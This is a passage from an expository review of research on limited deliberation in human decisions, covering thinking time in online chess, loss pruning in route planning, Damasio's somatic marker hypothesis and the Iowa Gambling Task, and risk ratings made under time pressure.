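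The close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers estimated eight utilities for each puzzle from the choices they were trying to explain, and took the prior from the same choices. However, one set of utilities had to work for all three time limits, which is a more demanding test. It is also unclear how much participants deliberated. They did not learn the answer to a fifth puzzle in the tests, which nobody had practised, even though it was just the most common puzzle with its colours reversed. They had probably learned to recognise the four practised puzzles. If so, the experiment mostly shows how long a recognised answer takes to override a habit.

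### Where chess players spend their time

Chess players know how much time they have, so they can choose which moves to spend it on. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) tested whether players spend it on moves where thinking helps, in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*. The researchers analysed 12.49 million games from the website Lichess in eleven formats, from one minute per player for the whole game to thirty minutes plus twenty seconds a move. They left out the first moves, which players often know by heart, and the ends of very long games.

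To measure how much thinking could help in each position, the researchers ran the chess program Stockfish twice. A search one move deep represented a player's first impression, and a search fifteen moves deep represented what careful thought could find. They defined the benefit of computation as the difference in winning chances between the two chosen moves, both judged by the deep search. In one position, the shallow search has Black capture a pawn with the queen. The deep search finds that White could then sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, so it has Black offer to trade queens instead. The benefit is large in this position, and it is zero whenever both searches pick the same move.

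Players thought longer in positions with a larger benefit in all eleven formats. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. The effect was somewhat stronger among better players. Within a single player's game, however, the correlation between benefit and thinking time was only about 0.07 to 0.2, depending on the format and the player's strength, so most of the variation in thinking time had other causes.

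A player cannot know before thinking what she will discover, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit, which is high when several moves look similar and closer study could reorder them. This measure predicted thinking times better. Even when their first impression was right, players spent longer on positions with a high expected benefit, which is sensible because they could not be sure it was right. The calculation still gives the imaginary player some information from the deep search, which it uses to set how uncertain each first impression is.

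The study's most useful step was to measure how much losing time reduces a player's chance of winning, separately from how long players thought. The researchers counted how often players won from equally good positions with different amounts of time left. Losing a few seconds hardly matters to a player with minutes left, but it matters a lot to one about to run out. The researchers used these win rates to calculate the longest a player should think for a given benefit. The calculation correctly implies that thinking time should rise more and more slowly as the benefit grows, and that players should think longer in slower formats.

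Some of the account's other predictions are wrong. Players should speed up as their clocks run down, but they were slowest in the middle of their time, and the time left affected them less than predicted. The format should also stop mattering once the position and the time left are the same, but it didn't. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may have a usual pace for each format and reuse it. They also note that people generally take longer when they have more options or a harder choice, which could produce part of the main result even if players didn't consider what they lose by using up time.

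### Does extra time produce better choices?

In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (2025), Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues checked whether thinking longer in the right places leads to better moves. They studied two common positions on Lichess, with more than 12,000 moves from each. In one, the shallow and deep searches agreed on the best move. In the other, deeper search raised the chance of winning by about 0.15.

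Players thought longer about both positions in slower formats, but the increase was much larger for the second. Their moves improved only in the second position, and the improvement levelled off after the fastest formats. Weaker players improved most, because strong players already found good moves in the quickest games. With only two positions, the result could depend on features specific to those positions. Players also choose their own format, so those who play slow games may differ from those who play fast ones.

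In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) avoided that problem by setting time limits at random in a simpler game. The game was a larger version of noughts and crosses, in which players try to get four in a row on a four-by-nine board. Thirty people played against computer opponents with 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move. The researchers fitted a search model to each person's moves to estimate how many moves ahead they planned. With more time, people planned further ahead but didn't play better.

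According to their model, people with more time also overlooked features of the board more often, and those lapses cancelled out the gain from looking further ahead. A longer search is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a choice when attention slips. Kuperwajs and colleagues suggest that chess players on Lichess may pay closer attention because they badly want to win.

The best chess players play much better when they have more time. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, compared 20 grandmasters who played each other both in standard games, at about three minutes a move, and in blitz games, at about 7.5 seconds. They scored the moves against a chess program's choices, in units of a pawn, leaving out standard openings and forced checkmates. The average loss per move rose from 0.20 of a pawn in standard games to 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20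 players did worse in blitz. Recognition could not replace deliberation even for these players, who had about as much practice at it as anyone alive. This is evidence against the view of some psychologists that expert skill is mainly fast recognition, which implies that a shortage of time should hardly hurt. Recognition did let the grandmasters play at a very high level in a few seconds, with errors that averaged less than half a pawn.

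### Stopping at a large loss

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) designed a task to test which lines of thought people drop when they can't follow them all. Forty-six volunteers planned routes among six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two different boxes, and each move won or lost a fixed sum. Participants first learned the layout, then tried to earn as much as possible in a given number of moves, from two to eight. Eight moves allow 256 routes, far more than most people would want to check.

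Most moves won 140 or 20 pence or lost 20 pence, but some carried a large loss, which was 140 pence for one group of participants, 100 for another and 70 for the third. A large gain often came right after the loss. In the 140 group, an equally good route always avoided the loss, so participants could ignore everything beyond it without earning less. In the other two groups, the best route sometimes included the loss.

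The researchers compared several models of how people plan. In the simplest, the person looks all the way to the end of every route. In the pruning model, she may stop after any move and count everything beyond it as zero:

value of a move = immediate payoff + (1 − γ) × value of the best continuation

The stopping probability γ takes one value after a large loss and another after any other move. The two values should be about the same if people stop only because looking far ahead is hard, but the first should be higher if large losses in particular make them stop.

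For illustration, suppose that a route begins with the large loss and continues to a gain of 140, while a safe route wins 20 and then loses 20. Let γ be 0.6 after a large loss and 0.2 after other moves. The safe route is really worth 0, and the planner values it at 20 − 0.8 × 20 = 4. The other route looks like this:

| Large loss | True worth of the route | Worth to the pruning planner | Money lost by taking the safe route |
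|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0 | −84 | 0 |
| 100 | 40 | −44 | 40 |
| 70 | 70 | −14 | 70 |

The planner prefers the safe route every time, and the mistake becomes more expensive as the loss becomes smaller.

The volunteers behaved much like this planner. The full look-ahead model predicted 77% of their moves, while a model with pruning and one further influence predicted 91%. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss. In a three-move problem, volunteers accepted a large loss to reach the gain that followed, but they tended to avoid the loss when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem.

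Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, could produce similar choices. Someone who feels a loss of 100 as if it were 240 will avoid the route even if she has looked ahead to the end. Huys and colleagues tested this by letting the model give each payoff its own weight. Pruning still improved the fit, but adding loss aversion to the best pruning model did not improve it further.

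They call the response Pavlovian, after Ivan Pavlov's work on learned reflexes. Something good or bad triggers such a response automatically, whether or not the response achieves anything. Pigeons, for example, keep pecking at a light that signals food even when every peck cancels the food. If people pruned because it served them well, the 70 group should have pruned less than the 140 group. The researchers found no such difference, and the 70 group lost the most money by pruning. However, with about 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

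The best model included another Pavlovian influence, an attraction to boxes that participants had learned were good. One box often led to the 140 gain, but moving there cost 20. With only one move left, participants could no longer reach the gain, and a different move would have won them 20. They still moved to the box about 40% of the time, relying on a quick valuation that a moment's deliberation would have shown to be wrong.

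Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, repeated the task with 61 people, 30 of whom were depressed and not taking medication. Participants again pruned strongly after large losses. The first study had found more pruning among healthy people with mild depressive symptoms, but the second found no relationship between pruning and depression. In the second study, people gave the large gain about three times as much weight as the equal loss, whereas in the first they had weighted losses about 1.4 times as much as gains. Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not cleanly separate pruning from a preference for risk. The estimated strength of pruning also depends on how the model treats gains and losses.

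### Switching to a simpler rule

Pruning shortens planning without changing the method, but people can also switch methods. Payne, Bettman and Johnson studied this switching in research they first issued as a report, *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986). They simulated different decision rules and then traced how people decided.

Suppose a person must choose among four gambles, each with four possible outcomes. To calculate every expected value, she has to read all sixteen payoffs. A simpler rule is to find the most likely outcome and choose the gamble that pays most if it happens, which requires reading only four payoffs. If she has time to read eight, she can calculate the expected values of only two gambles, but she can use the simpler rule to roughly compare all four.

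In simulations by Payne and colleagues, several heuristics were clearly more accurate than the full calculation under time limits, though no single heuristic did well in every kind of problem. The people they studied adapted to both time pressure and the kind of options they faced, and their methods largely matched those that were efficient in the simulations. Researchers can observe such methods by hiding the payoffs on a screen and recording the order in which a person uncovers them, as *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* describes. Someone who uncovers one outcome for every gamble is following a different rule from someone who uncovers every outcome of one gamble.

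People also need a way to choose which rule to use, because working out the merits of each one for every new problem would take longer than most decisions allow. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning*, argue that people learn from experience to predict how well each strategy will perform on a given kind of problem, and choose the one that best balances benefits against time and effort. A shopper might learn that comparing brands on one feature works for batteries but not for laptops. Lieder and Griffiths conclude that people gradually learn to use imperfect heuristics more rationally. Russell had proposed much the same for machines.

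Their account allows for bad choices by people who are new to a task, but it implies that unhelpful shortcuts should fade with practice. The loss pruning in the route-planning task is hard to reconcile with this, because participants pruned just as much when it cost them more. But they had only one 90-minute session, after a lifetime in which avoiding large losses had probably served them well. Running the 70-pence version for several weeks could help show whether the pruning is a reflex or a slowly learned strategy.

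### Do people use limited thought well?

Ortega and Stocker's participants could not choose how long to think, because they never knew when a trial would end. They may have drifted towards habit simply because time ran out. The chess players and the people choosing among gambles could adjust to the time they had, and they did. Resource-rational analysis, which applies bounded optimality to the human mind, goes further. It predicts that people make the best use of the mental operations available to them, given the time and effort each one takes.

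Evidence that people respond to the benefits and drawbacks of thinking is not enough to show that they use their thinking time near-optimally. A driver who slows down a little in fog is responding to the fog, but may still be driving much too fast. Finding that people could do better by using the same time differently would be evidence against near-optimal use.

Bastiaan Oud and colleagues reported in 2016 that people spent too long choosing between options of nearly equal value, where picking the worse one makes little difference. They used their time better when they were cut off for taking too long. *When time is money* describes experiments in which delay reduced what participants could expect to earn. Participants generally adapted, but those asked to aim for accuracy earned less than those asked to save effort.

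World champions may also misjudge their time. Vidulich and Tsang examined eleven world championship matches in which each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. The players spent more than six minutes a move on moves 11 to 20 and less than two on moves 36 to 40, and their errors grew as the limit approached. Once they received more time after move 40, they slowed down and their errors fell sharply. If they had divided their time perfectly, shifting a minute from an early move to a late one would not have helped. It looks as if they used too much time early, but the pattern does not prove this because positions at different stages differ in difficulty.

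Defenders can answer that watching the clock also takes effort, or that a habit which fails in one game works well in general. Either may be true, but Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs argued in 2020 that resource-rational analysis does not restrict what may count as a constraint, so models of different abilities often assume constraints with nothing in common. If theorists may choose the constraint after seeing the behaviour, they can model almost any behaviour as optimal. The chess study answers this objection well because it estimated the cost of time from win rates, and so could show that players departed from the best policy.

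Van Rooij's objection about tractability also applies here, because finding the best use of limited resources can be as hard as solving the original problem. Russek and colleagues reply that they do not assume players weigh costs and benefits explicitly, only that players behave approximately as if they did. That makes the claim easier to believe, but it still requires an explanation of how players come to behave this way, and the chess data don't show whether the cause is learning, evolution or teaching.

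Loss pruning is hard to judge for the same reason. Pruning at a large loss nearly halves the number of routes to check in some of these problems, and it is a good rule wherever large losses seldom lead to larger gains. Neither pruning study measured how often such gains follow large losses in ordinary life, so we can't tell whether the rule is close to the best one for people in general.

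## Patients who reason well and decide badly: frontal damage and the Iowa Gambling Task

Some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, just above the eye sockets, find it very hard to stop deliberating. They can describe their options and the likely consequences about as well as anyone, yet they make ruinous choices and may spend hours on trivial ones that most people settle easily. Antonio Damasio, a neurologist who studied such patients at the University of Iowa, concluded that they lack the feelings that normally guide a choice. His account is probably the best-known argument that people cannot decide well by deliberation alone.

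### EVR and Elliot

In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Damasio described a patient they called EVR, who had been careful and responsible at work and at home. When he was 35, surgeons removed a brain tumour, and the operation left him with damage to the ventromedial area on both sides. He then lost his job because he was unreliable and disorganised, he went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, and his long marriage ended. After a brief relationship with a disreputable partner, he had to move in with his parents. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, note that he still did at least as well as healthy people on virtually all standard tests of language, intelligence and attention.

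Eslinger and Damasio also reported that EVR took a long time over small decisions. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours. He compared the menus, the seating plans and the atmosphere, drove to each place to see how busy it was, and still could not choose.

Damasio, in *Descartes' Error* (1994), gave a fuller account of a patient he named Elliot. Elliot is almost certainly EVR, since the histories largely match and Damasio's group attributed the same test results to both. Elliot's tumour had grown to the size of a small orange and pressed on both frontal lobes from below. After the operation he understood the documents he had to sort at work, but he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort them by date, size or relevance. On other days he would stop sorting and carefully read a single document until evening. His employer dismissed him, and so did later ones. He lost all his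 savings in a venture with a disreputable partner, although friends had warned him. He also lost his claim to disability benefits for a time, because several professionals had found nothing wrong with his mind.

Damasio expected Elliot to do badly on the tests that usually reveal frontal damage. In one, the patient sorts cards by colour, shape or number, and has to notice when the examiner changes the rule without saying so. Elliot passed it easily. Jeffrey Saver, a colleague of Damasio's, then gave him social problems to think through, such as how to placate a spouse after breaking her flower pot, or what might happen if a bank teller handed over too much money. Elliot came up with as many workable solutions as the comparison group and paid more attention to consequences. At the end of one session, after listing many good options, he said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what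 to do!"

The tests had mostly required Elliot to describe options, not to choose one and live with the result. They also had not measured his emotions. He recounted the collapse of his life without any sign of distress. After looking at pictures of burning houses and injured people, he said subjects that used to move him strongly no longer did. Damasio reported the same combination of poor decisions and flat emotion in all twelve patients he had studied with this kind of damage.

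Later versions of Elliot's story depart from the published record. Psychiatric Times' *Antonio Damasio’s Descartes’ Error* describes him as "impulsive" and "sleazy" after surgery. Damasio found him charming and controlled, and *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) reports that EVR was not impulsive. In another well-known anecdote, a patient whom Damasio left unnamed spent half an hour choosing between two appointment dates. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used a patient of this kind to argue about what current AI systems lack.

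### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio explained these cases with what he called the somatic marker hypothesis, from the Greek word for body. A somatic marker is a bodily signal, learned from past outcomes, that marks an option as good or bad before the person analyses it. Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, sets out the mechanism in detail. Suppose that someone has a few seconds, in the middle of other business, to accept or refuse an investment with a very high return and a very high risk. The hypothesis describes her choice in four steps:

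1. **Learning.** She has made risky investments before and felt awful when they failed, with changes in her heart, gut and muscles. Her ventromedial cortex stored a link between that kind of situation and that state of the body.
2. **Reactivation.** The new offer resembles the old ones, so the link sets off an approximate copy of the earlier state. Her body may really change. Alternatively, the brain areas that register the body may behave as if it had changed, which Damasio calls the "as if" loop.
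3. **Narrowing.** The unpleasant state becomes attached to the thought of investing. It draws her attention to the possible loss, and she may reject the offer at once. This can happen without her noticing any feeling.
4. **Analysis.** She reasons about whatever options remain.

The narrowing step saves time. A person with ten options, each with ten possible outcomes, has 100 combinations to consider, but only 20 if markers eliminate eight of the options. Markers can also make an option more attractive. Damasio's examples include surgery and graduate school, which are unpleasant at first but which people put up with because the thought of the result feels good. A marker can therefore lead someone to accept a loss for a later gain, whereas the loss pruning in the route-planning task made people overlook the gain.

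Damasio accepts that markers can mislead. Many people feel safer in a car than on a plane, although flying is much safer, because a plane crash is so frightening to imagine. But he argues that people would do worse without markers. A person who relied on pure calculation would probably lose track of the gains and losses before she finished comparing them. She could write everything down, but that would take too long.

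The hypothesis predicts that an agent with intact reasoning but no markers will find all the options about equally good. The agent then has to choose by logic alone, which is slow and may leave out the lessons of experience. This fits EVR's behavior in the restaurant. But Damasio adds that random and impulsive choices are "a related pattern". That makes the prediction rather loose, because a patient who took an hour to choose and one who took a second could both count as evidence for it.

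The hypothesis combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that emotion helps people make good decisions. The second is that it does so through signals from the body, or the brain's imitation of them. The third and strongest is that people cannot reach a decision by deliberation in a reasonable time without such help. Emotion could help without involving the body, and it could improve decisions that people could still make without it.

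### Four decks of cards

Antoine Bechara, who worked with Damasio, designed a card game, now called the Iowa Gambling Task, to reproduce the patients' difficulty in the laboratory. The player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over cards one at a time from any of four decks. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The player does not know in advance that the game ends after 100 cards.

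| Deck | Payment per card | Penalties in ten cards | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, totalling $1,250 | lose $250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | lose $250 |
| C | $50 | five, totalling $250 | gain $250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | gain $250 |

The two decks that pay more per card therefore lose an average of $25 a card, and the other two earn $25. Players cannot take notes, and the penalties are too irregular to add up mentally. When Bechara and colleagues asked people with excellent memories and high IQs to keep track aloud, none could work out the net result of each deck. So players have to form a rough impression of which decks are worth choosing.

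The 1994 experiment compared EVR and six similar patients with 44 healthy people and nine patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain. The healthy players and the nine patients with other damage, some of whom had poor memories, tried every deck, favoured A and B at first, and gradually moved to C and D. EVR and the similar patients also tried every deck, but they kept returning to A and B. After a big loss they avoided the deck responsible for a few turns, as healthy players did, and then went back to it. EVR took the test four times over several months without improving, while healthy players got better with practice.

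The difference between the groups was large, and later studies with other patients have replicated it. However, the researchers selected patients with both ventromedial damage and a record of bad decisions. The experiment showed that the game can detect such people, but it could not show how often this kind of damage leads to bad decisions.

To test whether the patients cared too much about rewards or too little about penalties, Bechara and colleagues reversed the game, so that every card carried an immediate penalty and rewards came only occasionally. The patients avoided the better decks, which had the larger penalties, so they were sensitive to penalties. The researchers concluded that the patients were guided by immediate results and took little account of later ones, a condition they called "myopia" for the future.

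That description doesn't explain why the patients behaved this way. Damasio reports that by the end of the game, Elliot knew which decks were bad. When he played again months later, he still chose them.

### Sweating before a bad choice

To look for somatic markers, Damasio's group measured skin conductance, which rises when the sweat glands are slightly more active. In an earlier experiment, they had shown people a series of mostly dull pictures with a few disturbing ones. Skin conductance rose in healthy people when they saw the disturbing pictures, but not in patients with ventromedial damage, even though the patients could describe what was horrible about the pictures. The patients reacted normally to a sudden noise, so their sweat glands and nerves were working.

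In *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes Following Damage to Prefrontal Cortex*, Bechara, Tranel and colleagues (1996) then took the same measurements from seven patients and 12 healthy people during the card game. As the game went on, the healthy players began to sweat in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck, and the response grew stronger. The patients showed no such response before choosing, although they reacted after losing money.

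Damasio saw two possible explanations for the sweating. It might reflect an early alarm that steers people away from the bad decks, or healthy players might first work out that a deck is bad and then sweat because they know it. He preferred the alarm, partly for evolutionary reasons that do little to settle the question. Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues therefore ran another experiment, published in 1997, to find out whether the sweating or the knowledge comes first. Ten healthy people and six patients played the game, and the researchers stopped them after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask what they knew and felt about it.

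Before they could say anything useful about the game, the healthy players had started to sweat ahead of bad choices and to prefer the good decks. By about the fiftieth card they reported a hunch that A and B were riskier. By the eightieth, seven of the ten could explain which decks were bad and why. The other three never could, but they still chose well. Three of the six patients also worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing badly.

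These results appeared to show that a bodily signal guides people before they have any conscious knowledge of the decks. Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this in 2004. People with a partial idea about the decks may not mention it when asked an open question about what is going on, so Maia and McClelland asked more specific questions, such as how good each deck was on a numerical scale and what it would pay on average. By the time players started to prefer the good decks, they could usually identify them, and many could earlier. The knowledge they reported was often good enough to explain their choices without a bodily signal.

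Maia and McClelland did not measure sweating, so they could not show that knowledge came before the bodily response. Their detailed questions may also have made people think more about the decks. Even so, their experiment removed the main reason to believe that healthy players choose well before they know anything.

Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues replied in 2005 that the hypothesis does not require markers to be unconscious. They argued that feelings can help people act on what they know, and pointed to the patients who could identify the bad decks but kept choosing from them. The reply is consistent with Damasio's earlier writing, which allowed for both conscious and unconscious markers. But it gives up the most surprising result, and the remaining evidence comes from a few patients who may have had other problems learning from the game.

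### Whether the body has to be involved

Sweating before a bad choice does not show that the sweating, or the bodily state behind it, affects the choice. Skin conductance measures arousal, which can accompany hope as well as fear. In the original game, the bad decks, A and B, also have the largest payments and penalties, so players might sweat before choosing them only because more money is at stake. Ian Tomb and colleagues tested this in 2002 by changing the game so that the good decks had the larger payments and penalties. Players then sweated more before choosing the good decks, but still chose them.

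Damasio's group answered that a marker can be positive as well as negative, so a strong response before a good choice also fits the hypothesis. That may be right, but if a strong response before a choice from either kind of deck counts as support, researchers cannot use sweat measurements alone to distinguish a useful marker from ordinary excitement.

A better test is to study people whose brains receive less information from their bodies. In a 2006 review, Barnaby Dunn, Tim Dalgleish and Andrew Lawrence discussed a study of people with spinal cord injuries, which block many signals from the body to the brain. The patients played the card game about as well as healthy people. Dunn and colleagues considered the hypothesis a useful framework, but found little evidence that feedback from the body causes good choices.

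Supporters can reply that spinal injuries leave other routes open, including the vagus nerve, which runs from the organs to the brain without passing through the spinal cord. They can also appeal to the "as if" loop, in which the brain imitates a bodily state without the body changing. Damasio had proposed this loop before the spinal cord result, and suggested that people may use it more often than the body itself. But the loop makes the claim about the body much harder to test. If the brain can usually do without a bodily change, the hypothesis is close to one that many researchers who reject somatic markers would accept, which is that the brain stores how good or bad past situations were and recalls this when a similar one comes up.

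### Changing a first impression

Another explanation of the patients' choices does not involve emotion. In the original game, deck B pays $100 eight times before its first penalty, so players who take a few cards from it learn to favor it and later have to learn to avoid it. Psychologists call this reversal learning, and Schneider and Koenigs cite several studies in which people with ventromedial damage were poor at it.

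Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation in 2005 by reordering the cards so that losses in the bad decks came early. The decks' long-run value stayed the same, but players no longer had a good first impression to overcome. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. If they had been blind to the future, they should have done badly in both versions.

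The result also changes how to read Bechara's reversed game. The better decks in that game look worse at first, because their penalties are immediate and their rewards come later. A patient who can't revise a first impression would avoid them, as would a patient who ignores the future. The reversed game is therefore evidence against oversensitivity to reward as the explanation, but it does not favour myopia over poor reversal learning.

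But reversal learning cannot be the whole problem. In a study by Ami Tsuchida and colleagues that Schneider and Koenigs describe, patients had trouble both learning which of two decks was better and switching when the decks changed. Patients also have difficulty when there is nothing to learn. Asked which of two foods, colours or famous people they prefer, they answer less consistently than healthy people. They may choose X over Y and Y over Z, but then Z over X. Another group of patients kept choosing foods they had already eaten their fill of.

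These findings suggest that the damage makes valuation unreliable. The patients know what the options are, but their sense of how good each one is does not stay stable or keep up with events. Damasio meant something close to this when he suggested that Elliot's "decision-making landscape" had become flat. The findings are good evidence that people need something like heuristic valuation even for simple choices, but weaker evidence about emotion, because a brain could keep track of values without producing feelings.

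Several studies have also found poor play on the card game after damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area higher up on the outer side of the frontal lobes that supports working memory and planning. In Fellows and Farah's experiment, patients with this damage did badly whichever way the cards were ordered. The largest study that Schneider and Koenigs describe, with 344 patients, linked poor play most strongly to ventromedial damage, and linked poor planning and mental control to damage in other frontal areas. A low score may therefore have several causes, and is not enough to show that someone lacks somatic markers.

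### How much feeling the patients have lost

Damasio's argument depends on the patients having lost feeling but kept their reasoning. Elliot seems to fit this description unusually well. In the wider group of patients, both the loss of feeling and the intact reasoning are less certain.

Some studies support the idea that these patients lose feeling. Patients sweated less in response to disturbing pictures and emotional music, and in one experiment they reported less regret after learning that another gamble would have paid more. But Schneider and Koenigs describe a study in which patients reported normal feelings when researchers put them in different moods, and more negative emotion in general than healthy people did. A later study also found normal regret in patients with ventromedial damage, but reduced regret in people with damage further to the side. Irritability and a low tolerance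 for frustration are common after ventromedial damage, which suggests that patients still feel some emotions.

Bechara and Damasio suggested in 2005 that the damage affects feelings about what might happen but spares feelings about what has just happened. This would explain why patients sweat after losing money but not before choosing a risky deck, though it would not explain why they fail to react to disturbing pictures, which are in front of them at the time.

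Patients with frontal damage may also reason worse than Elliot's test scores suggest. In studies that Schneider and Koenigs review, patients thought of fewer workable solutions to everyday problems, such as being unable to pay a restaurant bill, and had trouble imagining future events. When they had to search for an apartment, they took longer than healthy people and found fewer suitable options. If the same damage reduces both feeling and the ability to imagine outcomes, either loss could cause a bad decision. Elliot did well at imagining options and consequences, so he supports Damasio's theory better than most patients do, but a single patient is limited evidence for a theory about everyone's decisions.

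### Whether deliberation can finish without feeling

Damasio offered a patient two appointment dates, a few days apart, and the man spent half an hour deliberating without choosing one. He took out his diary and went through the reasons for and against each date, including other engagements and the possible weather. When Damasio's team finally told him to come on the second date, he said "That's fine" and left.

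The day before, the same patient had driven to the laboratory on icy roads. He saw a woman ahead of him brake in panic and slide into a ditch, then drove calmly across the same patch of ice. Damasio thought that not feeling normal alarm had helped the patient on the road but hindered him with the diary.

Either date would have done, so more thinking could hardly have improved the choice. The value of computation, in the terms of Russell and Wefald's Othello program, was about zero or negative from the start. The man could compare the dates but did not recognise that comparing them was no longer worthwhile. Damasio suggests that most people would picture the wasted time and the impatience of those watching, feel uncomfortable, and toss a coin or let someone else choose. On this view, feeling helps people decide when to stop deliberating, as well as which option to take.

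People may well use feelings to stop deliberating, but it doesn't follow that an agent must. Protos, the medical program, had no feelings and used a formula to stop. The patient accepted a date as soon as someone else ended the discussion. A rule such as "if two dates are both free, take the earlier" would have saved the half hour, if he had remembered to use it.

The card game is also some evidence against the claim that deliberation can't finish without markers. The patients chose badly, but they completed all 100 choices, even though every turn offered four options and no certain answer. Long deliberation appears much more often in descriptions of individual patients than in the experiments, and it is not clear how common it is.

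A more recent case shows the two patterns in one person. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage*, studied MJ, a 59-year-old man. An assault 29 years earlier had damaged the ventromedial area on both sides of his brain. He had kept his job without difficulty, but he found it hard to weigh up options, especially when there were many, and could take more than half an hour to choose from a restaurant menu.

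MJ, 16 patients with damage on one side and 33 healthy people played a game that combined learning with betting. On each turn they chose one of two coloured squares and then decided how much to bet on it. Each colour had either a 30% or a 70% chance of winning, and the chances changed about every 12 turns. Both colours could be good at the same time, or both bad, so a player who had picked the better colour might still be wise to bet very little.

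MJ won £114, more than anyone else. The healthy players won about £14 on average, and the other patients about £8. MJ chose winning colours 57% of the time, against 52% for the healthy players, a difference that could easily be due to chance. His advantage came from betting more when he was likely to win. Healthy players tended to repeat the size of their last bet, and they bet less when the colour they had rejected also seemed good, although neither should have mattered. Manohar and colleagues found less of this bias in the patients, and suggest that the ventromedial area normally brings recent events and other options into a decision, whether or not they are relevant.

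One man's winnings in a game of chance are limited evidence, and his brain had almost three decades to adapt. The 16 other patients also showed less bias, but earned no more than healthy people. Still, MJ kept up with changing odds as well as anyone, which is hard to explain if ventromedial damage always prevents people from revising a first impression. He also had only two colours and a few bet sizes to consider at a time. A menu may offer dozens of dishes, and Damasio's hypothesis predicts that someone who cannot quickly rule out most options will have the most trouble with choices like this.

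## Hurried human judgement: risk ratings and public goods games

Damasio's patients seemed to lack a quick, reliable sense of what was good or bad for them. Most people have that sense and can also think further, so we might expect them to rely on it more when time is short. Psychologists have tested this by hurrying people who were rating dangers, choosing between gambles or deciding how much money to share with strangers.

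### Rating risks against the clock

People who rate a technology as risky tend to rate it as less beneficial, although actual risk and benefit probably go together, because societies seldom tolerate something very dangerous that does little good. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic reported in 1994 that people who liked an activity rated its risks as low and its benefits as high, while people who disliked it did the reverse. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people make both judgements by consulting one overall feeling. They called this the affect heuristic.

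Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick later described heuristics of this kind as substitution. To judge how much risk pesticides pose to society, a person would need to know how many people pesticides harm, how badly and at what doses. The question of how she feels about pesticides is much easier, so she answers it instead, usually without realising it, and reports the answer on the risk scale. If she dislikes pesticides, she rates their risk as high and, when asked about their benefits, the same feeling leads her to rate those as low.

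If consulting a feeling is faster than analysis, people's ratings of risk and benefit should be more closely related when they are hurried. Finucane and colleagues tested this with 54 psychology students in Western Australia. The students rated 23 items, including cars, cigarettes, chemical plants and bicycles, on a scale from 1 to 7, first going through the whole list for one rating and then again for the other. An on-screen clock gave 28 of them 5.2 seconds per item, after which the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit.

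The table gives the correlation between rated risk and rated benefit. The correlation would be −1 if one rating always fell by a fixed amount for each point the other rose, and 0 if the two ratings were unrelated.

| How the researchers calculated the correlation | Time pressure | No time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| From the average ratings of all 23 items | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| The same, without cigarettes and solar power | −0.69 | −0.62 |
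| Within each person, then averaged over people | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Across people for each item, then averaged over items | −0.37 | −0.12 |

Time pressure strengthened the negative correlation in every calculation, but by very different amounts. The difference is clearest in the last row. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation across people was 0.07 without time pressure and −0.71 with it, and 19 of the 23 items changed in the same direction. The difference within people narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, even when tested only for a change in the predicted direction.

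The time pressure was also mild. Both groups rated quickly, with hurried students taking about 4.4 seconds an item and the others about 5.5. Still, the result is hard to explain as carelessness, because random clicking would have pulled the correlations towards zero, and they moved further from it.

### Feeling or inference?

Nobody measured feelings in the timed experiment, so the students might instead have weighed each item's risks against its benefits and reported the balance on both scales. Finucane and colleagues ran a second experiment, without time pressure, to make this explanation less likely. Just over 200 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. One text described nuclear power's good safety record without mentioning any benefits. The average risk rating fell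 from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, as intended, and the average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

The results varied a good deal around these averages. The texts changed the target rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23% and did not change in the rest.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated this second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading that the risks were high lowered benefit ratings by about 1.0 point, and reading that the risks were low raised benefit ratings by about 0.7. Reading that the benefits were high lowered risk ratings by about 0.6. But reading that the benefits were low did not raise risk ratings, even though people accepted what they read, possibly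 because learning that natural gas can't power a refrigerator, for example, doesn't make people feel worse about it.

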